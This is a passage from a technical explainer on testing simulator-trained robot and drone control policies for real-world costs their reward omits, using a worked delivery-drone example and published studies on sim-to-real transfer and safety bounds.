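Liu and colleagues propose tests for this but report no results. The figures they give are instead about differences in what the agent observes. In one study they cite, GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the user wrote in Chinese instead of English, often because the model entered values in Chinese when the software expected English.

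One of the proposed tests offers an agent several tools that do the same job and lists each tool's price and speed in its description. If the agent picks the expensive tool, it is ignoring the cost, and training or clearer instructions might fix that. Another test hides a usage fee. An agent that incurs the fee may not have known about it, in which case the remedy is to show it the price.

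## Which tests find behaviour that is acceptable only inside the simulator?

The most informative test is to add the missing cost to the reward, retrain the policy and see what changes. If the new policy causes much less of that cost and scores almost as well, the old one was exploiting the omission. But the test works only for a cost that somebody has thought of and can calculate, and it doesn't measure how a real machine behaves, so other tests have to come before and after it. Most of the practices in the six steps below are published, but the sequence is a proposal, not an established standard.

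An invented delivery drone shows how the steps work. It carries parcels 6 km across a town where other drones also fly. Its policy chooses the path, the height and the speed, up to 20 m/s. Each delivery earns

reward = 20 − minutes taken

and a collision ends the run with no reward. After training, the drone flies at top speed 40 metres above the ground, takes five minutes and earns 15 points.

### Step 1: List the real costs

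The team writes down everything a delivery costs anyone, then reads the simulator's code and reward function to see what happens to each item.

| Real cost | What the simulator does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Late parcels | Subtracts minutes from the reward | Scored |
| Collisions | Ends the run with no reward | Scored |
| Near misses | Computes distances but charges nothing | Unscored |
| Noise over homes | Does not compute sound | Unmodelled |
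| Battery wear | Tracks charge but not ageing | Unmodelled |
| Flight restrictions after complaints | Stops long before they could happen | Outside the episode |

Listing the real-world costs and checking which ones the simulator leaves out finds omissions without any experiment. It can't show that the policy exploits them, and it misses any cost that nobody on the team thinks of, so a battery technician and someone who lives under the flight route should help write the list. *Physical AI* recommends auditing the success criteria. This check widens that audit and adds the step of sorting the costs by kind.

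The policy's inputs are also worth checking for omissions. *Coordinated Multi-Drone Last-mile Delivery* (2025) describes a learning system for delivery drones that observes a drone's location, its battery level and the delays of customers in its own and neighbouring areas. None of these inputs indicates noise or a nearby aircraft, so even if the reward penalised them, the policy would have little information to help it avoid them. However, the system only decides which areas a drone serves, and another controller could handle close encounters.

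### Step 2: Re-score recorded runs

The team next takes saved simulator runs and calculates the missing costs with separate models. For near misses, this needs only arithmetic on the recorded positions. Noise needs an acoustic model, which can be simple. Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM*, studied simulated air traffic over Austin, Texas. They fitted a formula to the predicted sound of a four-rotor NASA design flying level overhead at a distance of z feet:

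noise in decibels = 88.09 + 3.21 log₁₀ z − 2.62 (log₁₀ z)²

This gives about 74 decibels at 1,000 feet and 68 at 3,000. Its only input is height, so it could score recordings from a simulator that doesn't model sound. A parcel drone would need its own coefficients, because the NASA aircraft is much larger. In Murthy and colleagues' model, doubling the number of identical flights adds 3 decibels to the total, so a recording of one drone understates the noise residents would hear from a fleet.

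Suppose that each of 1,000 recorded deliveries causes 8 cents of battery wear and exposes 90 homes to more than 60 decibels, and that the deliveries include 12 near misses, defined as passes within 10 metres of another drone. These figures measure the costs, but they don't show that the policy exploits the simulator's omission of them, because any drone on this route might cause as much.

Re-scoring can reveal a problem that takes far longer than a simulated run to appear. Ségas and colleagues applied their heat model to 40-second simulated walks on flat ground. It predicted that the baseline's hottest motor would settle at 91 °C even when the robot carried no load, above the robot's shutdown temperature of about 86 °C. The real unloaded robot overheated after 111 minutes on the factory circuit.

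The method requires recordings of the cost model's inputs. A battery ageing model, for example, needs current and cell temperature, and if the simulator didn't save them, the team has to rerun the simulation. Errors in the cost model also affect the result directly, so the team needs to check the model against measurements.

### Step 3: Charge for the cost and retrain

The drone's team now subtracts battery wear from the reward:

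reward = 20 − minutes taken − w × cents of wear

The test involves training a new policy for each of several values of the weight w. In this example, a delivery at v metres per second causes (v/10)³ cents of wear, so we can find the best speed for each weight with calculus.

| Weight w | Speed (m/s) | Score before the charge | Wear (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
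| 0.5 | 16.1 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 12.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 1.5 |

At a weight of 0.5, the score falls by 8% and wear falls by almost half, so the uncharged policy was exploiting the omission, at least in the simulator. At 0.1 nothing changes, because the time saved by flying at top speed still outweighs the charge for wear. A team that tried only that weight might wrongly conclude that the omission was harmless. Plotting score against wear also shows where further savings start to lower the score more steeply. Going from no charge to 0.5 loses about 0.3 points for each cent of wear saved, while going from 1 to 2 loses about 1.4.

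Ségas and colleagues tested three weights on their heat penalty, with five training runs for each. The smallest did no better than a simple penalty on squared torque. Under a 5 kg load, the hottest motor's predicted temperature was 72 °C with the middle weight and 67 °C with the largest, but the largest made the robot follow speed commands less accurately on several kinds of terrain. They deployed the policy trained with the middle weight. It had more speed error than the baseline on stairs but ended up 20% closer to its target position on uphill slopes, so a penalty doesn't have to worsen performance everywhere.

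Penalising one cost can increase another. If the drone's team penalises only noise, the policy might climb from 40 to 100 metres and expose 20 homes to noise instead of 90. If all the other drones climb too, near misses might rise from 12 to 19 per 1,000 deliveries. Murthy and colleagues faced this conflict in their simulated air traffic, where each 500-foot increase in height reduced noise on the ground but raised a trip's energy use by about 5%. Their reward has separate weights for noise, separation and energy. Its energy term penalises each climb, and their tests count altitude changes instead of recalculating energy use, so the energy result depends on how closely climbs track energy use. The drone's team should re-score every policy on every listed cost, not just the one it penalised.

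Policies can also learn to exploit errors in the cost model. In *Who Earns the Safety?*, Wang (2026) trained heating controllers in simulated buildings, using a neural network to predict energy use. One controller found combinations of settings unlike any in the network's training data. Its energy use reached 2.6 million kilowatt-hours without a protective layer to block such settings, but stayed under 600 kilowatt-hours with the layer. One precaution would be to use one cost model in the reward and score the results with another that was not used in training.

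### Why domain randomization does not supply the charge

Training on many variants of the simulator does not replace this step, because domain randomization varies only the physics, while penalizing a cost cₜ requires changing the reward from rₜ to rₜ − w cₜ. The drone's team could vary the wind, the parcel's weight and the age of the battery, and the reward would still be 20 minus the minutes taken in every variant.

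The configuration files in *UniLab* (2026) set the variation in a robot's physics separately from the penalties in its reward. The rough-ground task for the Unitree Go1 quadruped varies the robot's mass by −1 to +3 kg, scales its motor-control gains by 0.5 to 2 and pushes it at intervals, but keeps the weight on joint power at −0.00002. The flat-ground task for the same robot varies the gains by 10% and does not penalise power or torque. Similarly, Ségas and colleagues trained their baseline policy with random payloads of up to 5 kg, but the robot still overheated when carrying 5 kg.

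Badly chosen randomization ranges can even increase a missing cost. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) reports that policies trained with too little added weight made a legged robot walk in a low stance, which raises joint torques and the risk of early wear.

Randomization can help indirectly when it turns a missing cost into a failure that the reward does count. If some simulated deliveries began with the battery at 30%, flying at top speed might drain it before the drone arrived. The delivery would then fail, so training would favour saving energy. But since the policy can observe the charge, it might learn to slow down only when the battery was low. Randomization works well for preparing a policy for uncertain physics, provided that reality lies within or near the range of the variants, as *Optimization, Optimal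 Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains.

### Step 4: Run the policy in a second simulator

A policy that relies on an error in one simulator should do worse in a simulator without that error. *UniLab* tested this by moving policies for a humanoid robot between two physics engines without retraining, with 100 episodes in each. Policies for walking, dancing and flipping off a wall completed every episode in both engines. On a shuttle run, switching engines reduced success from 100% to 92% for a policy trained in one engine, and from 97% to 91% for a policy trained in the other.

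The researchers scored each policy with the same reward weights in both engines, so any change in score came from the physics. The comparison therefore tests for wrong physics but not for costs missing from the reward, since those were missing in both engines. To look for missing costs as well, a team has to re-score the new recordings as in step 2.

For the drone, the second simulator might include the air that rotors push downwards. Suppose the policy often flies the drone just below others. This is harmless in the training simulator, but in the second one the drone loses height and, in 6 of 1,000 deliveries, hits a roof.

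Cost is one obstacle to testing policies in a second simulator. Morgenstein and colleagues describe teams that settle on a single trusted "validation sim" and then find it too expensive to support another. The second simulator is also no longer a fully independent test once a team has used it to choose between policies, because a good result there is partly due to that selection.

### The ANYmal D audit

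In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a neural network that simulates the ANYmal D quadruped. The network predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and joint commands, then uses that prediction as input for the next one. The network's developers had released ten 20-second recordings of a simulated robot trotting on flat ground without falling.

Singh rebuilt the simulator, trained versions of it on these recordings and trained policies inside those versions. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes when Singh ran them in a conventional physics model of the robot.

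The policies' simulated scores were misleading. Policies trained in three rebuilt simulators scored between 3.79 and 5.13. One trained in the developers' released simulator scored 2.07 but fell in only 10% of its physics episodes.

Much of this is due to the recordings, which contained no falls from which the network could learn to predict the end of an episode. Even when Singh supplied the true movements leading up to a fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. Training also led the policies to states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the developers' own policy.

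A fall would have reduced these policies' reward by ending the episode early, but the simulators almost never produced one, so falling acted like an unmodelled cost. The physics was also wrong, since the simulated robot stayed up when it should have fallen. The result is not carry-over, because the walking itself failed in the second simulator and Singh tested nothing on a real robot. The second simulator's physics model was built by hand, but walking in it was possible, since the developers' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

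More varied data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics model, some with heavy noise or random motion, and trained a new simulator on them. This simulator subtracted a penalty from the reward when its predictions were uncertain. The penalty outweighed the reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode after one step. Singh attributes part of the failure to two design mistakes, so it is unclear whether better training on such data would have worked.

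Before training anything in a simulator, a team can run a policy it already trusts there. One of Singh's simulators predicted the physics model more accurately than the released simulator did, up to 100 steps ahead, but the developers' policy fell in 39% of its episodes in Singh's simulator and in none in the released one. Among 19 related simulators, this check was better than short-range prediction error at identifying those that produced walking policies. However, the check may only have measured how far each simulator had drifted from the released one, from which all the others descended.

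### Step 5: Compare with a pilot or a conventional controller

Testers can also compare the policy's re-scored costs with those of a trusted controller. Suppose an experienced pilot flies the drone's route 50 times in the simulator at about 15 m/s. Each delivery takes 6.7 minutes and causes 3.4 cents of wear, less than half the policy's 8 cents. The pilot has no near misses, but this is weak evidence that the pilot is safer, because at the policy's rate of 12 near misses per 1,000 flights, a set of 50 would include one only about 45% of the time.

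The pilot and other operators then watch replays of the runs that look least like human flying. They might notice that the drone waits for a clear landing spot above a school playground, because the simulator penalises waiting there no more than waiting anywhere else. Nobody had put this problem on the list in step 1. The review is mainly meant to find such omissions, and no calculation in steps 2 to 4 can replace it.

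The comparison has precedents in this field. A Navy squadron commander spotted the forbidden head-on gun shots in the 2020 dogfights, and comparison with a conventional controller showed how much current a learned quadrotor controller was wasting. There is no published method for combining such a comparison with a review by operators.

People can also miss a behaviour's drawbacks when they don't experience them. The pilot who fought the dogfighting agent felt no g-forces in his chair, and a drone pilot wearing headphones would not hear the rotors. An unusual manoeuvre may also be an improvement, so reviewers should check what drawbacks it has and who they affect.

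The measure of success should also not reward a policy for doing nothing. In Singh's study, the policies trained in two badly damaged simulators never fell because they stood still, and they ranked third and fourth of nine on the original measure. Singh then introduced a score for following speed commands, on which standing still gets 0.069 and the developers' policy gets 0.942. A drone that stays parked also has no near misses, so the comparison should hold the number of deliveries fixed.

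### Step 6: Move to hardware, then to guarded flights

Real tests can begin where a failure would do little harm. The drone's team could run the motors on a stand, fly on a tether, then fly over an empty field with other drones as traffic, and finally cross the town with a safety system ready to take over. At each stage the team would measure current, sound on the ground and distance to other aircraft. Battery ageing takes months to measure, so early flights can test only the ageing model's inputs.

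To measure carry-over, the team also has to fly the policy from step 3 that was trained with the cost included, on the same routes and at a similar wind speed. The team should use the empty field for any policy that might pass too close.

*Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2024) compares real flights with simulated ones. The researchers trained a policy to help an eight-rotor drone hold its course in wind. The policy adjusted a conventional controller's speed commands by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction. After five real flights, the researchers estimated the wind from how the drone drifted when it received no horizontal commands, then repeated the flights in simulation with that wind.

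| Measure | Short route, simulated | Short route, real | Long route, simulated | Long route, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance off course | 0.49 m | 1.18 m | 0.54 m | 1.29 m |
| Greatest distance off course | 2.00 m | 4.62 m | 2.04 m | 4.99 m |
| Time more than 2 m off course | 0% | 15.9% | 0.2% | 20.7% |
| Time more than 5 m off course | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Whether this transfer was safe depends on how much room the drone has. The university's plain-language summary of the work by Coursey and colleagues describes the flights as within safe limits of about 2 metres. The average distance was within that limit, but the real drone spent about a sixth to a fifth of its time outside it.

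The researchers looked for what had changed by comparing the distribution of each measurement in simulation and in flight. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and about 0.693 when they don't overlap. The drone's heading stood out because the simulated drone always faced the same way, while the real autopilot turned the drone towards each waypoint.

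They also trained two neural networks on simulated flights, one to compress and reconstruct the measurements and the other to predict the next state. On the real flights, both made their largest errors when the drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated drone. The training had randomised the wind and the direction of flight, but not this way of steering. Such methods can expose a difference that nobody had listed, if a sensor records it.

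The drone's heading may not explain why it strayed further off course, since Coursey and colleagues saw no significant extra deviation on the southward legs. Another possible cause is that the real drone used different low-level control software. Real flights with the learned part switched off would have helped separate these explanations, but the paper reports none.

The study measures a performance gap rather than a missing cost, because its reward and safety measures all track distance from the planned line and leave out energy, noise and wear. But the design would work well for studying those costs, because replaying each flight in the same wind rules out wind as one obvious explanation for a difference.

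Some checks are possible before the new policy flies. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* describes how to test a simulator-trained policy using only records from a safe policy already in service. For the drone, those would be the existing autopilot's flight logs. The test can detect excessive near misses only if the logs include distances to other aircraft.

### How a safety limit can hide a bad habit

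Suppose the drone's safety system steers it away whenever another aircraft comes within 15 metres. The team reports no near misses in 500 deliveries over the town, but the log records 60 interventions by the safety system. The policy that was penalised for near misses in training also has no near misses, but with only 3 interventions, so it relies on the safety system far less.

A filter that corrects unsafe commands can make a controller look safe even if the controller has learned nothing about safety, which Wang calls the filter-masking problem. The study measured how far each building's predicted temperature would fall outside the comfort range, before and after correction. For a controller with hand-written rules, correction reduced the average violation from 0.736 to 0.302.

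But the six learned controllers in the same table had small violations before correction and larger ones afterwards, in one case rising from 0.028 to 0.159. A protective layer can therefore add problems as well as hide them. One of the two layers kept commands close to past data, which isn't necessarily best for comfort. A team should record and score both the policy's original commands and what the machine did.

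Measuring only task success can also miss unsafe behaviour. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), real robots completed about 80% of their tasks on average with or without a filter that slows them near people. Without the filter, one policy succeeded in 77% of trials, but none of those successes was safe.

A policy trained with a safety system switched on can learn to depend on it if the reward doesn't penalise the system's interventions. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to study such effects. In one task, a simulated spacecraft had to dock while staying under a speed limit, and a backup controller took over when the spacecraft was about to exceed it.

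| Docking task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with backup on | Success with backup off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents came to depend on the backup in some training runs but not in others that differed only in their random starting point. Penalising the backup's interventions made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. Agents that trained without the backup and were penalised for breaking the limits were consistently among the best.

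The direct test is to run the policy with its safety system switched off. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) does this for 100 episodes per trained policy and records safety margins at every step. This is safe in simulation but would be reckless with a drone over a town, so the drone's team has to leave the safety system on and count how often it blocks the policy's commands.

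A useful log records the command the policy requested, the command the drone carried out, the limit involved, and the size and duration of the correction. It should also include takeovers by a human pilot and limits that act silently, such as a motor driver that caps current. Public accounts of the X-62A flights do not include such a record.

The count of 60 overstates how many near misses the flights would have had without the safety system, because most drones that come within 15 metres never come within 10. At the simulator's rate of 12 near misses per 1,000 deliveries, the 500 flights would have produced about 6. The team can estimate the real number by loading the 60 recorded situations into the simulator and running the policy from there without the safety system, but the estimate would be affected by the simulator's errors about how nearby drones move.

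## How well do simulator results predict real costs, and what can be guaranteed?

Some simulators predict fairly well which of several robot policies will complete a task most often in reality. The studies that test this measure task success, so they reveal little about heat, wear or near misses. Statistical methods can give an upper bound on a real cost, sometimes before a new policy has run on the real machine, but only if someone has defined that cost and can measure it.

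### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether a policy that beats another in simulation also beats it on a real robot. They trained nine policies to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point. They scanned a laboratory room in 3D, loaded the scan into the simulator Habitat, and ran every policy on the same routes in the real room and the simulated one, for a total of 405 runs in each.

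Their measure, the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), is an ordinary Pearson correlation. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

A value of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, while a value near 0 means that a better simulated score does not predict a better real one.

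With the simulator set up much as in a 2019 public competition, the coefficient was only 0.18 for success, defined as stopping within 20 cm of the goal. Almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. The coefficient was 0.603 for a second score that also rewards short paths, but 9 of the 36 pairs of policies still changed order between the simulator and the room.

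One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the surface, so policies learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them. The simulator measured each slide as a straight line, which could cut through the wall, so some measured paths were shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact.

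Turning off sliding in the test raised the coefficient for the same nine policies to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score. The number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five.

Three of the nine policies had trained with sliding on. In scans of other buildings, switching it off lowered their path scores by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.17 for the other six, so they probably relied on it more. Training with sliding had inflated their simulated scores, but they did no worse than the others in the real room, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.55. The comparison isn't clean, because the other six had trained with random movement errors that may not have matched the real robot's.

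Nine policies is also a small sample. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 simulator settings using the same policies and real runs, which inflates the result in the same way as the simulation optimization bias. But there was a good physical reason to switch off sliding, so much of the improvement is probably genuine.

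Sliding is a physics error, but the study also left out a cost. Neither score counted damage from collisions, although the researchers stopped any run after 40 collisions to protect the robot. If a policy had scraped its way to the goal in both simulation and reality, the simulator would have seemed to predict the real result successfully.

### Newer simulators and what they predict

Simulated costs can correlate highly with real costs even when the amounts are wrong. Suppose three policies use 100, 120 and 140 joules per metre in simulation and 200, 260 and 320 in reality. The correlation is exactly 1, yet each policy uses at least twice the predicted energy on the real robot. Finding either the correlation or the size of the error requires measuring energy use in both simulation and reality.

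Later studies have mostly continued to measure success. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) used the same coefficient and found that simulated tests predicted real results better when they copied the real experimental conditions, such as the number of demonstrations each policy learned from. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates on three tasks. *SimFoundry* (2026) allows either success or normalised reward as the score, but the reward reflects a cost only if it already includes a penalty for that cost.

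*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports less favorable results. The researchers tested five policies that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements, using three simulators and real hardware. They ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones, changing one aspect of the task at a time. The table shows how well each simulator's ranking of the policies matched the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

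| Simulator | Appearance changed | Layout changed | Instruction reworded | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed, but its ranking was useless when the appearance changed. With five policies, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the rank correlation to 0.9, so small differences in the table mean little. Briefly training the policies in REALM before testing them there raised its average to 0.88, though too much of this training can hide how a policy copes with unfamiliar conditions.

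All these figures come from success rates. If a simulator's accuracy varies this much between two ways of changing the same task, its accuracy in predicting success is weak evidence that it would predict motor heat.

### Learning from a few real trials

The transferability approach uses a few real trials to learn where a simulator can be trusted. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes it as a way to make an optimization algorithm account for the simulation's limits.

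*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) describes an evolutionary algorithm that breeds controllers in simulation. Engineers occasionally run one on the real robot and measure how much its behavior differs from the simulation. A regression model learns to predict this difference from a description of the controller, including for controllers that have not been tested on the robot. The algorithm then looks for controllers that do the task well and have a small predicted difference. One result took 11 tests on the physical robot and 200,000 in simulation. According to *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), a later study measured the difference in a similar way for a flapping robot, a type that is notoriously hard to model.

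Whether this helps with a missing cost depends on what the engineers compare. If they compare only the distance walked, a gait that covers the predicted distance while overheating a motor counts as fully transferable, and the search will favour it. They could also record motor current in the same real trials, train a second regression model to predict it, and have the search keep it low. The simulator would not need to compute current. However, a dozen trials might be too few to predict current well across thousands of different gaits.

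Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use real trials to correct a simulator's average. They run some tasks in both places and many more in simulation alone. In the simpler version of their method,

estimated real score = average of the extra simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 extra simulated runs. In 40 paired trials, it succeeds 75% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality. Subtracting that 15-point gap from 80% gives an estimated real success rate of 65%. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid however inaccurate the simulator is. In tests on robot arms, it reached similar precision with 20–25% fewer hardware trials, but it saved no trials when the simulator was too far from reality.

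They measured success and partial completion, but the formula works for any score with a known minimum and maximum, including a cost. Estimating an unmodelled cost takes many real measurements because the thousand simulated runs don't help. A simulator that doesn't compute motor heat in effect reports zero every time, so the formula reduces to the plain average of the real measurements.

### Training the simulator against an adversary

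Some simulators, like the one for the ANYmal D, are neural networks trained on recordings. Developers usually aim for a small average prediction error, but a policy trained inside one can seek out the exceptions. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose training the simulator for the worst case instead:

choose the simulator M̂ that minimises max over π of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

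Here V_π(M) is the total reward that policy π earns in the real world M, and V_π(M̂) is what it earns in the simulator M̂. The quantity between the bars is the performance gap, and the maximum is the largest such gap across policies.

Nobody can check every policy, so Dann and colleagues consider an agent that acts in the real world and receives the simulator's prediction error as its reward at each step. They prove that the worst performance gap across policies is at most a constant times the most error such an agent could collect. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train this agent to go where the simulator is most wrong. The developers add the data it gathers there to the training set and repeat the cycle.

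A related bound shows what the guarantee depends on:

worst gap ≤ γ · L · κ · (average prediction error on the data)

γ is the discount on later rewards, and L limits how sharply a policy's expected reward can change between similar states. The coverage constant κ describes how much more often a policy might visit a situation than the data did. If γL is 10 and the average error is 0.01, a κ of 5 limits the gap to 0.5, while a κ of 100 limits it only to 10. If some policy can reach a situation that the data never included, there is no finite κ and no guarantee.

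On five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 in sensitive regions, such as those near joint limits and ground contacts, but on one task, a pendulum, it raised the average error. In a second set of four tasks, policies trained only in the learned simulator did almost as well as possible in the target environment, while a standard method failed on three.

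The "real" environments in these tests were themselves simulated. The method would be dangerous on an actual aircraft, because the error-seeking agent flies wherever the simulator predicts the aircraft's response least accurately.

The main analysis also takes the reward as given. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static is "perfect" by their standard, because the static doesn't affect any policy's reward. By the same reasoning, a walking simulator without motor temperature is perfect if the reward ignores heat and no motor gets hot enough to stop the robot during a run. Training a simulator to meet this standard therefore doesn't optimize it to predict unscored costs accurately.

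Their extension to learned rewards offers a way around this by adding the difference between real and predicted reward, |r − r̂|, to the error that the agent seeks. Engineers still have to think of a cost, measure it on the real machine, and subtract it from the real reward, but the agent will then look for places where the simulator gets that cost wrong.

### Limiting a real cost before deployment

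*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* puts an upper bound on the cost itself. Its method, Dejavu, decides whether a candidate policy trained in simulation may replace the one already in service, using only real runs of the current policy. It multiplies the cost recorded at each step by a weight:

weight at step t = product, over steps 0 to t, of (candidate's probability of the recorded action ÷ current policy's probability of it)

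If the candidate policy would have been twice as likely to take the recorded actions as the policy that took them, the cost that followed counts double. The average of these weighted costs estimates the candidate's real cost. Dejavu adds a margin for limited data and approves the candidate only if the result is below a set limit.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The cost at each step lies between zero and a known maximum.
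- The weights never exceed a known cap.
- Nobody trained or chose the candidate using real data from the current policy.
- The first policy in service is safe, or has passed a test of its own.
- The real runs are independent, and the machine and its starting conditions don't change over time.

The assumption about weights rules out many ordinary controllers. An autopilot that always gives the same command in the same situation has zero probability of giving another, so its logs contain no evidence about a candidate that would act differently. The delivery drone's existing autopilot could supply usable logs only if it had varied its commands at random, with known probabilities.

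An optimistic simulator is one that predicts lower costs than the real machine incurs. Such a simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the test relies on real runs, but it does increase the amount of data needed. A candidate that seemed well below the limit in simulation may be only just below it in reality. When random variation in the weighted costs is the main obstacle, the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to

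ln(1/α) · (1 + σ²/s²)

where α is the accepted chance of error, σ is the spread of the weighted costs and s is the slack, the distance between the candidate's real cost and the limit. When σ is much larger than s, halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of runs. A candidate that is over the limit has negative slack, so collecting more data does not help it pass.

In three benchmark tasks, each test allowed up to 1,024 or 4,096 new runs, depending on the task. Over a series of tests, the method used the equivalent of about 8,000 to 9,600 full-length runs. If each run were a five-minute drone delivery, 1,024 of them would take 85 hours. A delivery company could collect that much flight data in normal service, but an experimental fighter programme could not.

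These tests also used a second simulator in place of reality, with changes such as a different mass or stronger motors. The assumption that capped weights average 1 didn't fully hold. The average fell to between 0.80 and 0.98, which makes a candidate's cost look lower than it is. Even so, unsafe policies stayed within the 10% chance of failure that the researchers allowed.

"Safe" here means that the average cost is below the limit, so accidents can still happen. The tests also discounted later costs by 1% per step, so a cost at step 500 counted less than 1% as much as the same cost at the start. A motor overheating late in a run would barely count. The calculation would omit a cost outside the episode, such as airframe life, unless someone included an estimate of it in the cost at each step.

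### What clean trials can show

Most teams have no such test and rely on a record of trials in which nothing went wrong. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without an event | Highest rate still allowed |
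|---|---|
| 21 | 13.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The X-62A made 21 test flights in its first campaigns with AI agents. Even if no agent had approached a structural limit on any of them, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 13% of flights. One event would raise that upper bound to about 21%. Each bound applies to the whole system that flew, so the delivery drone's 500 flights without a near miss limit its near-miss rate to 0.6% only with the safety system switched on.

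Trials are rarely fully independent. Flights in the same week share weather, airspace and crew, so 21 of them may carry less information than the formula assumes. Machines also age, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that wear changes a robot's stiffness and the play in its joints, so a clean record on a new robot may not hold for an old one.

These numbers apply to events that either happen or don't. Estimating a cost that arises on every run, such as power use, takes far fewer trials because each one gives a measurement. A few dozen flights can show that one policy draws much more current than another, but they can't rule out a rare collision.

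Updating the policy between trials weakens the evidence further. Suppose a team flies 15 times, changes the policy, then flies 6 more times, all without an event. The new policy has only 6 flights, so its event rate could be as high as 39%. If the team updates the policy after every flight, the latest version has only one flight, and the bound rises to 95%. The 21 flights still put a bound on the average rate across the versions that flew, but the next version might be worse than that average. Shield AI was updating its agents between test flights, so this applies to at least some of the X-62A record.

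Engineers may have good reasons to think that an update made the policy safer, especially if it fixed a known fault, but flights from before the update can't confirm this. It is also misleading to restart the count after each incident and announce the first run of 21 clean flights, because even a policy with a high incident rate will eventually have such a run.

Dejavu handles updates by dividing the allowed chance of error among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of it, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. The shares never add up to more than the whole, however many tests follow, so the chance of ever approving an unsafe policy stays within the allowed total. After each approval, the method collects new data from the policy now in service. The full version wastes less of the allowance by passing an approved test's share on to later tests.

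### What official standards require

Official standards for simulation address omitted effects mainly by requiring documentation. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, requires developers to record a model's assumptions and the limits within which it is valid, and to warn decision-makers when a use violates them. The US Defense Department accredits a simulation for a specific purpose, and its documentation standard, MIL-STD-3022, includes a section for assumptions, limitations and the risks they create. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers support their safety case with simulation if they show that the tool is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests.

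A team could meet all of these requirements and still train a policy in a simulator that omits a real cost. For example, it might record that its flight model treats the airframe as rigid. That simplification is reasonable for studying how the aircraft turns, but it becomes a problem when a training algorithm runs millions of simulated fights with no penalty for hard turns. Reviewers accrediting the model for a specific purpose should catch this if they treat training a policy as a new purpose and ask what the policy could gain from each recorded limitation. The correlation that the UN regulation requires would reveal the problem only if the physical tests measured the load on the structure.
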